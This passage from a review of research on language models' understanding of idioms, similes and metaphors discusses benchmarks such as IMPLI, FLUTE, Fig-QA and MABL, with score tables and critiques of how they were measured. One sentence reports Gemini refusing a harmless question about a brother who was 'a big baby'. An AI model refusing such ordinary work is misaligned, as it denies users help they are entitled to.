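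The gain doesn't seem to depend on knowing the particular idiom. The best model got 84.65% of the pairs right when the idiom statements covered the idiom and 82.39% when they did not. This looks like the general learning that Stowe and colleagues did not find, but it is weaker evidence than a test with separate folds. The fine-tuning pairs and the test pairs both draw on MAGPIE, so BART's fine-tuning data may have included some of the "uncovered" idioms with their definitions. The two percentages also cover all the pairs, including the entailments that every version handled well.

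### Fixed and flexible idioms

Stowe and colleagues also compared fixed idioms, like "kick the bucket", with flexible ones, like "spill the beans". They expected RoBERTa to find the fixed ones easier, because a phrase that always looks the same is easier to memorise. They gave each idiom a flexibility score, the percentage of its appearances in the test data that differed from its basic form, and compared this with RoBERTa-base's accuracy on that idiom.

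The researchers found no relationship between an idiom's flexibility and the model's performance on entailments or adversarial definitions. For idioms in literal sentences, they found a weak relationship in which the model did better on more flexible idioms, the opposite of what they had predicted. The correlation was .188, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If there were no real relationship, a correlation this strong would turn up by chance about 1.6% of the time.

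They tentatively suggest that the model memorises one figurative meaning for each fixed phrase and applies it even when the phrase is literal. If it has learned that "in the docks" means "under scrutiny", it may infer from a literal use that the marina is under scrutiny. Flexible idioms appear in more varied forms in its training data, so the model is less likely to have stored a single meaning for the whole phrase and may rely more on the surrounding words.

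This would be a case of memory interfering with interpretation, but the evidence for it is slight. Flexibility accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how the idioms rank by accuracy. The flexibility score is also crude, since a change of tense, as in "kicked the bucket", may count as flexibility. And a model could accept the marina sentence just because of the shared words, even if it had not learned the idiom. Replacing "in the docks" with the definition of some other idiom could test this. A model that had memorised "under scrutiny" should accept the unrelated definition less often, while a model that relied on overlap should accept both about equally.

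### Results from larger models

Large language models have since done better on the metaphors in both datasets. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) prompted seven models without fine-tuning them. Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in 2024, did best. It scored 95.43% on the metaphor pairs from Chakrabarty and colleagues, compared with RoBERTa-large's 88.09%. On *IMPLI*'s handmade metaphors it scored 95.04%, compared with 85.55%.

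The prompt greatly affected smaller models' accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 43.39% of the first set right when the prompt simply asked whether one sentence entailed the other, and 86.13% when it explained the task and included two solved examples.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri doubt that these scores show an understanding of metaphor. They had another model rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally. If metaphor was the hard part, this should have made the task easier, but Qwen's accuracy fell to 88.58% on the first set and 87.57% on the second. The paired sentences also had less wording in common after the rewrite, and the researchers conclude that this overlap affects the scores more than metaphor does.

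However, some of the rewritten sentences still contained metaphors, and others no longer meant the same thing, which made their original labels wrong. In one, a fashion house's "muse" became someone who "worked as a model" there, which doesn't entail that she was its muse. The researchers describe such errors but don't count them, so it is unclear how much of the drop these errors explain.

Qwen also cannot have been using RoBERTa's shortcut often. It made about 33 mistakes on *IMPLI*'s metaphors, and even if all of them were on non-entailments, it still got about 88% of those right despite the shared wording. Overlap may have helped it in a more legitimate way, because when two sentences differ in only one or two words, it is easy to see which words to compare.

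RoBERTa did much worse on the idioms in *IMPLI* than on the metaphors, but the evidence on how larger models handle idioms is poor. Cheng and Bhat tried Mistral-7B, which got 46.50% of the handmade idiom pairs right, less than the 54% it would have got by always answering "non-entailment". They used it as a classifier instead of prompting it, and they lacked the computing power to fine-tune it fully. When they trained only the final layer, which chooses the label, the score rose to 49.09%. Llama's score rose from 43% to 86% with a better prompt, which suggests that scores this low may be due more to the method than to the model.

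## What happens when test idioms and similes are kept out of fine-tuning?

When Stowe and colleagues kept the test idioms out of RoBERTa's extra training, that training barely helped. Two other benchmarks also keep their test expressions out of the training set, but models fine-tuned on them did much better, with about 80% accuracy on the first and eventually about 95% on the idioms in the second. Some of this success comes from questions that a model can answer without interpreting the figure of speech. Neither benchmark measures accuracy on familiar expressions, so it is also unclear how much accuracy the models lost on new ones.

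### A story test

In *It's not Rocket Science*, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested models by asking what happens next in a story. They took 554 idioms from online dictionaries and searched their collection of self-published novels for sentences containing them. This produced 1,455 stories, each consisting of one such sentence and the four before it, about 80 words in all. The researchers built stories around 520 similes in the same way.

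Online workers then wrote two possible next sentences for each story, one plausible and one implausible. The workers saw the idiom's definition or the simile's deleted adjective, and had to write sentences that depended on the right interpretation without giving it away. In one story, a boy admits to making a thousand dollars from a fixed fight, and Lucky Luciano laughs that this is "chicken feed". In the plausible continuation, the boy is advised to hold out for more next time. In the implausible one, the speaker guesses that the money was more than he could have made as a fighter.

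The dataset has 5,101 idiom questions and 4,996 simile questions. No idiom or simile in the test set appears in the training set. The test sets have 1,542 idiom questions and 1,520 simile questions, but many questions share a story. The simile test has nearly ten questions per simile, so it covers only about 160 different similes.

The models had varying amounts of training on the task:

| Model | Training on this task | Idioms | Similes |
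|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 53.6% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3 | None | 60.2% | 62.4% |
| UnifiedQA | None | 67.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-3 | 6 examples in the prompt | 54.1% | 51.7% |
| PET | 100 examples | 66.1% | 55.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, without the story | Full training set | 65.0% | 67.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | Full training set | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| People | None | 92.0% | 95.0% |

Guessing would score about 50%. UnifiedQA is a version of T5 trained on 20 question-answering datasets, and PET is a method for fine-tuning a small model on a few examples. The human scores are averages for two native speakers, who did not see the definitions.

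RoBERTa beat the far larger GPT-3 by about 20 points, but RoBERTa had also learned how the workers wrote. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the two continuations, with no story and no figure of speech, still got 65.0% and 67.9%, better than GPT-3 did with the whole story. GPT-3 without examples was also at a disadvantage because the researchers took the continuation it gave the higher probability as its answer, and a sentence can be likely English without making sense in the story.

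The story raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 17 points on idioms and 12.5 on similes, so the model clearly used the story, but it may not have used the figure of speech. In the story with the mountain lake, a man is "lowering his voice, softening his eyes" before the simile appears. The plausible continuation describes him as "more calm", which a reader could guess from his behaviour alone. The continuation also contains the adjective that the researchers had deleted. A baseline with the story but without the idiom or simile would show how often the model can choose correctly from the other details, but the study doesn't report one.

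The similes were not entirely new to RoBERTa either. They were held out of fine-tuning, but the collection of novels they came from was part of its pretraining text, so it had probably been trained on the original sentences with their adjectives still in place. It is unlikely to have memorised many of them, since each appeared in one obscure novel, and the workers' continuations were new.

Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the models did slightly better on idioms than on similes because they already knew some common idioms. That would fit RoBERTa's scores. People, who can easily interpret a new simile, did better on similes. But GPT-3 without examples also did better on similes, and the study doesn't compare common idioms with rare ones, which would test the explanation more directly.

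### Adding hints about context and literal meaning

Cooper found that second-language readers often worked out idioms from the context or the literal meanings of the words. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to give RoBERTa similar help.

The "literal" version got its hints from COMET, a model trained to complete statements of everyday knowledge. For the idiom "run the gauntlet", for example, COMET produced statements about "run" and "gauntlet", such as what each is used for or where it is found. For a simile, it listed properties of the vehicle (the thing something is compared to). The "context" version used a related model, ParaCOMET, which read the story up to the sentence before the figure of speech and inferred what the narrator wanted, needed or felt.

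Each question came with 12 hints. RoBERTa scored both continuations once with each hint, and the continuation with the higher total was its answer.

| RoBERTa's hints | Idioms | Similes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| Context | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| Literal meaning | 83.5% | 80.6% |

The largest gain was 1.5 points, or about 23 of the 1,542 idiom questions, and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. On similes, the literal hints raised the number of correct answers by about three.

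Some of the hints were relevant to the idiom. For a story where a man was no longer "up for grabs", COMET produced the clumsy hint that "grabs" is capable of "hold on to". With this hint, the model chose the right continuation, which mentions other available bachelors. Another hint for the same story, that "grab" desires making money, led the model to the wrong answer.

However, the content of the hints may not explain the gain. With only one kind of hint at a time, accuracy was between 82.2% and 83.2% for all 12 kinds, slightly above the 82.0% without hints. If every kind helps a little, the benefit may come from something other than the content, such as the different training set-up. Giving the model hints from unrelated stories would have tested this.

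### Writing the next sentence

A model that writes the continuation itself can't pick up clues from a worker's wrong answer. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three versions of GPT-2 XL to write the next sentence, one without hints and one with each of the two kinds of hint. Three online workers who knew what the idiom or simile meant judged each result. They rated sentences for 50 idiom stories and 50 simile stories as plausible or implausible. For a separate set of 100 idiom stories and 75 simile stories, they picked the best of the three models' sentences.

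| Writer | Idioms: plausible | Similes: plausible | Idioms: chosen as best | Similes: chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 56% | 60% | 15% | 18.6% |
| GPT-2 XL with context hints | 68% | 68% | 45% | 16% |
| GPT-2 XL with literal hints | 48% | 76% | 13% | 46.7% |
| People | 80% | 88% | – | – |

Here the hints made a much larger difference. Context hints helped most with idioms and literal hints with similes, as expected if idioms are hard to work out from their words and similes depend on a property of the vehicle. The plausibility ratings are rough, since a difference of 12 points is only six stories out of 50, but the choices between the models show the same pattern. Oddly, literal hints helped more than context hints with choosing a continuation to an idiom, but less with writing one. This is another reason to doubt that RoBERTa's small gains came from knowledge about the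 words.

Even for the model with context hints, 72% of the implausible continuations were inconsistent with the idiom. After a story described two characters as "thick as thieves", meaning that they were close friends, the model wrote that they would always be looking for opportunities to steal. For the model with literal hints, 50% of the implausible continuations were inconsistent with the simile, and another third didn't fit the story. In one of these, the dogs' owners, who stood "like a scarecrow convention", were jumping and barking.

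### FLUTE and its explanations

Chakrabarty and three other researchers tried a different way of checking the reasoning behind a right answer. In their dataset, *FLUTE* (2022), the model must explain the label for each NLI pair, as in *e-SNLI*, which uses literal sentences. GPT-3 drafted the text, online workers edited it and experts reviewed it.

*FLUTE* has about 9,000 pairs. Idioms account for 2,000, similes and metaphors for 1,500 each, and sarcasm and plain paraphrases for the remaining 4,000. The figurative sentence is the hypothesis this time, and the premise is literal. For example, "the assembly hall was now like a steam sauna" follows from a premise in which the hall is hot and moist, and contradicts one in which it is cold and dry. The accompanying explanation is that a sauna is a hot, moist place.

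The same figurative sentence can appear with either label, so a model can't rely on the hypothesis alone. In *Effective Cross-Task Transfer Learning for Explainable Natural Language Inference with T5*, Bigoulaeva, Sachdeva and colleagues (2022) found that a T5 model got 92.2% of *FLUTE*'s labels right when given both sentences, 65.5% when given only the hypothesis and 56.3% when given only the premise. Always answering "contradiction" would get about 57% right.

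But the sauna example has the same weakness as the earlier antonym pairs, because a model can answer it correctly using only a loose association between saunas and heat. *FLUTE* has no neutral pairs and nothing like *IMPLI*'s misleading definitions.

*A Report on the FigLang 2022 Shared Task on Understanding Figurative Language* (Saakyan, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition based on *FLUTE*. Two programs compared each explanation with a reference explanation, and the average of their results gave a score from 0 to 100. The competition reported accuracy at three thresholds. At 0, only the label had to be right. At 50 and 60, the explanation also had to reach that score. The official baseline, the larger T5-3B trained on *FLUTE*, got 81.7%, 74.8% and 48.3% at the three thresholds.

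The thresholds measure how closely an explanation resembles the reference, which isn't quite the same as how good it is. Online workers also rated the systems' explanations, from 0 to 100, for 150 pairs that every system had labelled correctly. The two winners had beaten the official baseline by 15 points at the threshold of 60, but their explanations received average ratings of 75.0 and 75.3, barely above the baseline's 74.4.

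### What training on FLUTE taught T5

*FLUTE* compares T5 trained on its own figurative pairs with T5 trained on the literal pairs of *e-SNLI*. The label accuracies on the test idioms and similes were:

| Training data | Idioms | Similes |
|---|---|---|
| *e-SNLI* | 84.8% | 61.2% |
| *FLUTE* | 79.2% | 62.8% |

The test has 250 pairs of each type, so training on figurative language reduced the number of correct idiom pairs by 14 and increased the number of correct simile pairs by four. However, the model trained on *FLUTE* wrote far better explanations.

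The difference could be largely in the form of the explanations. *FLUTE*'s explanations tend to define the figure of speech and then apply the definition to the sentence; one begins "To beg to differ is to disagree with someone". A model can learn this pattern from any set of idioms, but it has to get the definition of a held-out idiom from elsewhere, usually pretraining. A good explanation of a held-out idiom therefore shows that the model has learned the idiom's meaning, but not that it could have inferred it.

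Training on *FLUTE* can improve the labels more than the table suggests. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Just-DREAM-about-it*, trained the same size of T5 on the same data with different settings and got 94.7% of all the test labels right, 13 points more than the official baseline. Saakyan and colleagues attribute the difference to these settings. The 79.2% on idioms probably also reflects how the researchers trained T5 more than what it could learn from figurative examples.

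Gu and colleagues entered the competition with a more elaborate system. A second model, DREAM, first described the situation in each sentence, for example its likely consequences, and T5 received these descriptions along with the pair. The descriptions of consequences left label accuracy at 94.7% but raised accuracy at the threshold of 60 from 60.4% to 63.3%, enough to tie for first place.

These overall scores are a poor guide to performance on idioms and similes, because half of the test consists of sarcasm and plain paraphrases. Bigoulaeva and colleagues break down the scores of a small T5 model on part of the training data they had set aside. The model got 100% on sarcasm and 98% on paraphrases, but only 72.5% on idioms and 65.4% on similes.

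### Are the test expressions really new?

Saakyan and colleagues write that they selected the test pairs at random. If they had drawn the pairs individually, the test idioms would not be new to the model, because an idiom in *FLUTE* usually appears in several pairs and some of those would have stayed in the training set.

Phelps, Pickard and colleagues (2024), in *Sign of the Times*, counted 479 idioms in the training set and 69 in the test set, with none in both. The number of pairs supports this count. If the 250 test pairs had been drawn at random from the total of about 2,000, they would have covered roughly 200 different idioms. They cover only 69, with 3.6 pairs per idiom, almost the same as the 3.7 in the training set, so whoever selected them must have drawn whole idioms, with all their pairs.

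The evidence is weaker for similes. Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe both the idioms and the similes in the test as new, but they don't give a count. Even with no exact repeats, the fine-tuning and test sets could contain near matches, with "like a sauna" in one and "like a steam sauna" in the other.

Test idioms can also get into fine-tuning in another way. Bigoulaeva and colleagues, who tied for first place with Gu and colleagues, trained T5-large on *e-SNLI*, then on *IMPLI* and finally on *FLUTE*. Phelps and colleagues calculated from the published answers that this model had a macro-F1 of 0.952 on the test idioms. Macro-F1 averages a score for each label, so a model can't do well by favouring one. It is close to accuracy on these evenly balanced pairs, so the model got about 12 of the 250 wrong.

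If *IMPLI* defines any of the 69 test idioms, the model may have learned their meanings from it. Some overlap is likely, since both datasets use well-known English idioms. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cut *IMPLI* to the size of *FLUTE*'s training set and don't report whether they checked for shared idioms.

Their other results suggest that any leak had little effect on the overall score. T5-large got 93.3% of test labels right after training on *FLUTE* alone, 93.2% with *IMPLI* added and 92.5% with both *IMPLI* and *e-SNLI*. But idioms are only a sixth of the test, so losses elsewhere could hide a gain on them. When the smaller T5 was tested on the set-aside training data, adding *IMPLI* raised its accuracy on idioms from 72.5% to 78.1%. That gain could come from learning particular idioms or from practice with idioms in general. Comparing the two lists of idioms, and scoring the shared ones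 separately, would help to show which.

### Larger models without fine-tuning

More recent models do about as well on *FLUTE*'s idioms without being trained on *FLUTE*. Phelps and colleagues asked them whether the second sentence followed from the first. A later study, *Stands to Reason* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025), tested open models, including versions trained to write out their reasoning before answering.

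| Model | Year of study | Macro-F1 on *FLUTE* idioms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 0.820 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2024 | 0.924 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 0.936 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 2024 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2025 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2025 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained to reason | 2025 | 0.948 |
| Llama-70B | 2025 | 0.921 |
| Llama-70B, trained to reason | 2025 | 0.947 |

The scores above 0.91 are too close together to rank the models, since the difference between 0.914 and 0.956 is only about ten pairs. A few errors had nothing to do with idioms. For example, Gemini refused to answer a question about a brother who was "a big baby", and Phelps and colleagues counted the refusal as wrong.

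The 2024 study already described the test as saturated, meaning that it could do little to distinguish good models from better ones. All of these models are much weaker than the best available in late 2026.

Flan-T5-XL has the highest score in the table, 0.956, despite having only about three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Flan-T5 is a version of T5 trained on more than a thousand tasks, including SNLI and MNLI, so it had a lot of practice at this kind of question. The same model scored only about 0.45 on each of two tests that ask whether a phrase is idiomatic or literal in a given sentence. Phelps and colleagues suggest that a model may not need to know the idiom to do well on *FLUTE*, because it can use other information in the two sentences.

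The 2025 study gave smaller models definitions of the idioms, written by the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, to test how much this would help. The score rose from 0.577 to 0.663 for the smallest reasoning model and from 0.812 to 0.864 for the next smallest. It fell slightly, from 0.929 to 0.908, for a larger one that had probably already learned most of the idioms. Even with the definitions, the smallest model got about a third of the pairs wrong, so unfamiliar idioms can't be its only problem.

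Keeping the test idioms out of *FLUTE*'s training set makes no difference for models that researchers only prompt. *FLUTE* has been public since 2022, so the test pairs may even have been in those models' pretraining data.

### The missing comparison

As the example of Models A and B showed, we can't tell how much accuracy a model loses on new expressions without its score on familiar ones. RoBERTa got 82% on the held-out idioms in the story test, but the study doesn't report its accuracy on new stories with idioms from its training set. If that accuracy were 95%, the loss on new idioms would be 13 points, but if it were also 82%, there would be no loss.

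The gap between RoBERTa and people isn't enough to answer this question, because the gap might be just as large on idioms RoBERTa has trained on. RoBERTa may, for instance, misunderstand the stories.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest that one of their systems, which predicted the label and wrote the explanation in separate steps, overfitted. At the threshold of 60, it got 55.1% on the test, compared with 61.7% for their ordinary T5, though the two had been only one point apart on the set-aside training data. The researchers think the new idioms and similes in the test may be the reason. But this system got 94.7% of the test labels right, more than the ordinary T5, which is hard to reconcile with a failure on new expressions. The comparison on the set-aside data also used a smaller T5 than the test comparison did.

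Gu and colleagues come closer to making the missing comparison, though by accident. While developing their system, they set aside a fifth of *FLUTE*'s training pairs. If they chose these at random, nearly all the idioms in them also appeared in the rest. Their plain T5-3B labelled 94.8% of the set-aside pairs correctly and 94.7% of the official test, where the idioms were new. Idioms and similes make up a third of the official test, so a ten-point drop on them would have lowered overall accuracy by more than three points.

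This suggests that T5 lost little on new expressions, but a smaller drop could have gone unnoticed. Sarcasm and paraphrases, which are easy, make up half of the official test but only about 43% of the training data. The set-aside pairs may also have been harder in one respect, because some of their figurative sentences probably appeared in training with the opposite label, which would mislead a model that had memorised those sentences with their labels.

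A competition on noun compounds did make the comparison deliberately. Systems had to decide whether phrases such as "sugar daddy" were idiomatic or literal in a sentence. In one setting, the training data included other sentences with the same compounds, and in the other it didn't. Phelps and colleagues give the macro-F1 scores for English:

| System | Compounds in the training data | Compounds not in the training data |
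|---|---|---|
| Baseline (multilingual BERT) | 0.886 | 0.707 |
| Best entry | 0.964 | 0.902 |

The baseline lost 18 points on new compounds and the best entries lost six. The best entry on new compounds scored 0.902, which on its own would make it seem to have generalised almost perfectly.

Part of this loss may come from having no earlier label to repeat, which has little to do with meaning. If a compound is nearly always idiomatic in the data, a model that has seen one labelled example can repeat that label without using the new sentence. When Phelps and colleagues gave the smallest Flan-T5 a few labelled examples of each compound, its score across three languages rose from 0.333 to 0.821, the highest of any model they prompted on that test. They suspected that it was repeating labels in this way.

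A model can use the same shortcut whenever the test and training sets share expressions. For example, *Unified Representation for Non-compositional and Compositional Expressions* (2023) reports that every idiom in the test set of the *MAGPIE Corpus*'s standard random split also appears in the training set. A model could therefore score highly on that split by learning each idiom's usual label.

A fair comparison would need equal numbers of both labels for every expression, and *FLUTE*'s idioms nearly provide this. Researchers could split the idioms into two halves, fine-tune one model on each half, and test both models on new sentences containing every idiom. Each idiom would appear in only one model's fine-tuning data, so differences in difficulty between idioms would cancel out. But this would measure only what fine-tuning contributes, because the idioms would still have appeared in both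 models' pretraining data.

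## Can models interpret figures of speech written for the test?

For *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2022) paid people to invent figures of speech that were probably not in models' pretraining data. On the resulting test, Fig-QA, the best model without special training scored 68% in 2022, while people scored 94%. That gap has since almost disappeared in English, but models do much worse on similar tests in languages such as Kannada.

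### Opposed pairs

Liu and colleagues asked online workers in the United States to write creative comparisons that would rarely appear in books or on the internet but that people could still easily understand. Each worker wrote two expressions that began with the same words but had opposite or very different meanings, and added a literal interpretation of each. The screen showed three random words for inspiration. The researchers checked all 13,324 results by hand and kept 10,256.

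One pair is "Her commitment is as sturdy as oak" and "Her commitment is as sturdy as plywood". The possible interpretations are that she was committed or uncommitted. Liu and colleagues call all the items metaphors, but many, like these two, are similes. These two also name the property, sturdiness, so the reader only has to decide how sturdy each material is.

The pairing guards against word association. A model that relies on associating "sturdy" with "committed" will choose "committed" both times and get one of the two right. A model given only the interpretations will also score 50%, because each interpretation is right once and wrong once. The shortcut that let a hypothesis-only model score 67% on SNLI is therefore no better than chance here.

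But pairing doesn't stop a model from associating the vehicle with the answer. Another pair compares the comfort of a mattress to sleeping on a cloud or on rocks, and "rocks" suggests discomfort on its own. The plywood item is a better test, because few texts connect plywood with a lack of commitment.

### Scoring a pair

Liu and colleagues did not ask the GPT models which interpretation was right. They measured how probable each model found the expression when it was followed by each interpretation. For an expression x₁ with the correct interpretation y₁ and the wrong interpretation y₂, they calculated:

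P(y₁ | x₁) = P(x₁, y₁) / (P(x₁, y₁) + P(x₁, y₂))

Here P(x₁, y₁) is the probability of the whole text, expression and interpretation together, adjusted for its length. The model is right if the result is above 0.5. With made-up probabilities, the oak and plywood pair might come out like this:

| Expression | Followed by "She was committed" | Followed by "She was uncommitted" | Result for the correct interpretation |
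|---|---|---|---|
| As sturdy as oak | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.060 / 0.100 = 0.60 (right) |
| As sturdy as plywood | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.030 / 0.075 = 0.40 (wrong) |

The model favours "committed" by three to two in both rows. Changing oak to plywood did not change its choice, so it gets one item right without using the comparison.

### The scores in 2022

| Model | Without training on Fig-QA | After fine-tuning on Fig-QA |
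|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.93% | 62.65% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 65.35% | 81.94% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 68.41% | – |
| BERT | 58.14% | 85.69% |
| RoBERTa | 66.18% | 90.32% |
| People | 94.42% | – |

Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to fine-tune Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3. BERT and RoBERTa can't produce the probabilities in the formula, so for the middle column the researchers first trained them on WinoGrande, a two-choice test of everyday reasoning. The human participants were ten volunteers, half of them non-native speakers of English, who saw no examples beforehand.

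Before fine-tuning, the GPT models behaved much like the model in the made-up example. Liu and colleagues compared each interpretation's score from the formula with its probability when no figure of speech came before it. The correlation was .81 for GPT-2, .79 for the similar GPT-neo and .74 for GPT-3. A model that always chose by the figure of speech would show almost no correlation, because every correct interpretation would score close to 1 however common its wording was. Fine-tuning reduced the correlation to .42 for GPT-3 but only to .68 for GPT-2.

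Liu and colleagues also used a stricter score that exposes this habit, counting only the pairs in which both members were answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that ignored the figure of speech would score 0%. People scored 89.7%. The fine-tuned models scored 80.4% (RoBERTa), 70.6% (BERT) and 50.0% (GPT-3 Curie). Without fine-tuning, Curie scored 17.4%, which is worse than random guessing.

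But Curie's pair scores don't fit the accuracies in the table. To get 65.35% of the items right, a model must get both items right in at least 31% of the pairs, since it can get at most one right in each of the others. The pair scores do fit Curie's results on a reversed version of the task, where it had to choose the expression that matched a given interpretation. It got 58.46% of those right before fine-tuning and 74.83% afterwards. The published pair scores may therefore belong to the reversed task, in which case Curie did better than that on the ordinary one.

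Both people and models had trouble with sarcastic comparisons, such as "as bubbly as still water" for a dull girl. But Curie also made mistakes that are hard to imagine a person making. Even after fine-tuning, it interpreted a ball described as "a big red sun" as small. People got 64 items wrong, and Curie missed only 13 of those. That is about the overlap expected by chance, since Curie missed roughly a fifth of the whole test.

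### Did fine-tuning teach interpretation or the format?

Fine-tuning raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 24 points. The model can't have learned much about the world from Fig-QA's 8,016 training examples, and it had already reached 89.22% with a smaller training set. Its knowledge of plywood, coal and kindergartens must have come mostly from pretraining.

The examples could also have taught the model something about how people use similes, namely that "as sturdy as plywood" can mean "not sturdy". Or they could have taught it that the test always offers two interpretations, exactly one of which is right, which is useful only for taking the test.

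The answer format affects how well a model scores. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and two other NLI datasets. It scored 50.47% when it could answer "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". They then subtracted its "contradiction" score from its "entailment" score for each of the two interpretations, and took the one with the higher result as its answer. This raised its accuracy to 66.32% without further training. In many cases the model had favoured the right interpretation, but not strongly enough to label it an entailment.

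That still leaves a gap of 24 points between the NLI model and the one fine-tuned on Fig-QA. In *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, RoBERTa-large got 85% of the similes right after training on MNLI alone, although the wrong answers there were also opposites. Fig-QA's similes are probably harder for it because so many of them name a property that the vehicle lacks.

Differences in fine-tuning also affect the comparison between models. BERT and RoBERTa saw both interpretations of each expression, while the GPT models saw only the correct one. This may be why BERT overtook Curie, a much larger model.

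Fine-tuning raised Curie's score from 75.0% to 87.5% on items that depend on knowledge of everyday objects, but only from 78.4% to 83.2% on items that depend on cultural knowledge. If fine-tuning had taught only the format, it should have helped about equally with both. Liu and colleagues suggest that cultural references vary so much that practice with some helps little with others. If so, part of the gain on objects came from similar comparisons in the training data, rather than from learning the format or a general skill.

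A better test would fine-tune another model on literal examples in the same format. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Attia, Diab and Solorio, 2026) did something similar in Arabic. It fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 explanations of poems, then tested whether they could choose between two interpretations of each of 150 Egyptian idioms. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.33 points, but fell by 2.39 points when the models were instead trained on 980 questions about Arabic language and grammar.

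So practice with figurative language seems to have helped when practice with questions did not, even though the models trained on poems and were tested on idioms. But the effect is small and uneven. Llama 3.1 gained about seven points and another model lost one. The average gain was also the only statistically significant one among about a dozen averages that Attia and colleagues calculated, so it could be luck.

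### Has the gap to people closed?

Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023) report in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* that GPT-4 scored 91.27% on Fig-QA's test set without fine-tuning. They asked it which interpretation was better. For 3.35% of the items, its response was that neither was a direct interpretation, and they counted these responses as wrong. When it did choose, its accuracy was about 94.4%, the same as people's.

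GPT-4's result can't be compared fairly with GPT-3's 68.41%, because GPT-3 wasn't given the two interpretations side by side. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, though, because its training data ended in September 2021 and Fig-QA was not public until 2022. The same can't be assumed of later models, whose training data extends past Fig-QA's release.

Models' scores depend on how researchers ask the question. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri showed models one interpretation at a time and asked whether it followed from the figure of speech. This is probably harder than the original test, because a model can't compare two interpretations and choose the better one. The best of their seven models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 89.48% on the development set. *Comparative Study of Multilingual Idioms and Similes in Large Language Models* (2024), by Khoshtab, Namazifard and colleagues,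 had models choose between two interpretations, and Qwen2-72B scored 94.3% on 200 English items.

Scores were much lower in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which added two paraphrases of the wrong interpretation to each Fig-QA item, making four options. Seven models scored between 46% and 52%. Ye and colleagues describe this as near chance, but chance with four options is 25%.

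The new options also don't seem hard enough to cause such trouble. For a blanket "as insulating as a wet tissue", the right answer is that it doesn't keep the speaker warm, and the other three options all mean that it does, so a model could find the right answer by picking the odd one out. With four options, GPT-4 scored 50.77%, down from 91% with two, and a far smaller Llama model scored 46.04%. Since such different models scored so similarly, the more likely cause is a fault in the items or the answer key.

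Leaving that result aside, the best models roughly matched people on Fig-QA by 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these, so a test on which people score 94% probably reveals little about them.

### Comparisons from other cultures

Fig-QA's workers all lived in the United States, and their comparisons rely on things that Americans know. "As classic as pancakes for breakfast" means very classic to an American, but a Japanese reader might take it to mean the opposite. For *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (2023), Kabra, Liu and colleagues machine-translated samples of Fig-QA into French, Hindi and Japanese. They found that 13% to 40% of the translations were wrong, and that 17% to 20% of the expressions would not have made sense in the other culture.

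For the MABL dataset, native speakers of seven languages wrote more than 6,300 new expressions in pairs. In one Kannada example, food is "as sweet as neem", which makes sense only to a reader who knows that neem is a bitter herb. Apart from pronouns, only six things appear as vehicles (the things that others are compared to) in every language, including English: the sky, ants, the ocean, fire, the sun and the day.

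Kabra and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on English examples and tested it on the other languages. They also tested it on English translations of the same items. Khoshtab and colleagues later tested seven newer models, without fine-tuning, on 200 items per language. The last column shows the best score among those seven models.

| Language | XLM-R, original language | XLM-R, translated into English | Best newer model, original language |
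|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | – | 94.3% |
| Indonesian | 78.1% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Hindi | 67.6% | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| Swahili | 58.2% | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| Javanese | 60.9% | 68.1% | 78.3% |
| Sundanese | 60.4% | 70.1% | 76.8% |
| Kannada | 58.1% | 63.7% | 61.9% |

Kabra and colleagues used translation to divide XLM-R's loss into two parts. For Kannada, translating the items into English raised the model's score by 5.6 points, roughly what it had lost by not knowing the language well. It still scored 17.8 points lower on the translated items than on the English ones, a gap the researchers attribute to unfamiliar ideas. For Swahili, poor knowledge of the language accounted for more of the loss than unfamiliar ideas did. Swahili speakers also used more of the same vehicles as the Americans, including many from nature and Christianity.

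Mistranslations account for some of the remainder, so unfamiliar ideas account for at most 17.8 points. The translated items were in the language and format used to fine-tune XLM-R, but it still did much worse on most of them, so training on that format wasn't enough when the comparisons came from elsewhere.

The loss extended beyond items with obvious cultural references. XLM-R correctly answered 61.7% of the items that the annotators had labelled as cultural and 64.0% of all items. The annotators may have seen much of their own culture as common sense and left it unlabelled.

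Neither study reports human scores for these languages, so the size of the gap between models and people is unknown. But other fluent speakers checked every item in MABL, and they could probably interpret more than 62% of the Kannada ones. More recently, *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) found that even high-performing models sometimes translated figurative expressions in Moroccan Arabic literally.

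### Idioms, similes and step-by-step prompts

Khoshtab and colleagues also compared similes with idioms. Their similes came mostly from MABL, and most of their idioms from MAPS, a collection of proverbs placed in short conversations. They added Persian to both. Each model answered directly and then again with a prompt that asked for its reasoning and gave one worked example. The averages across languages were:

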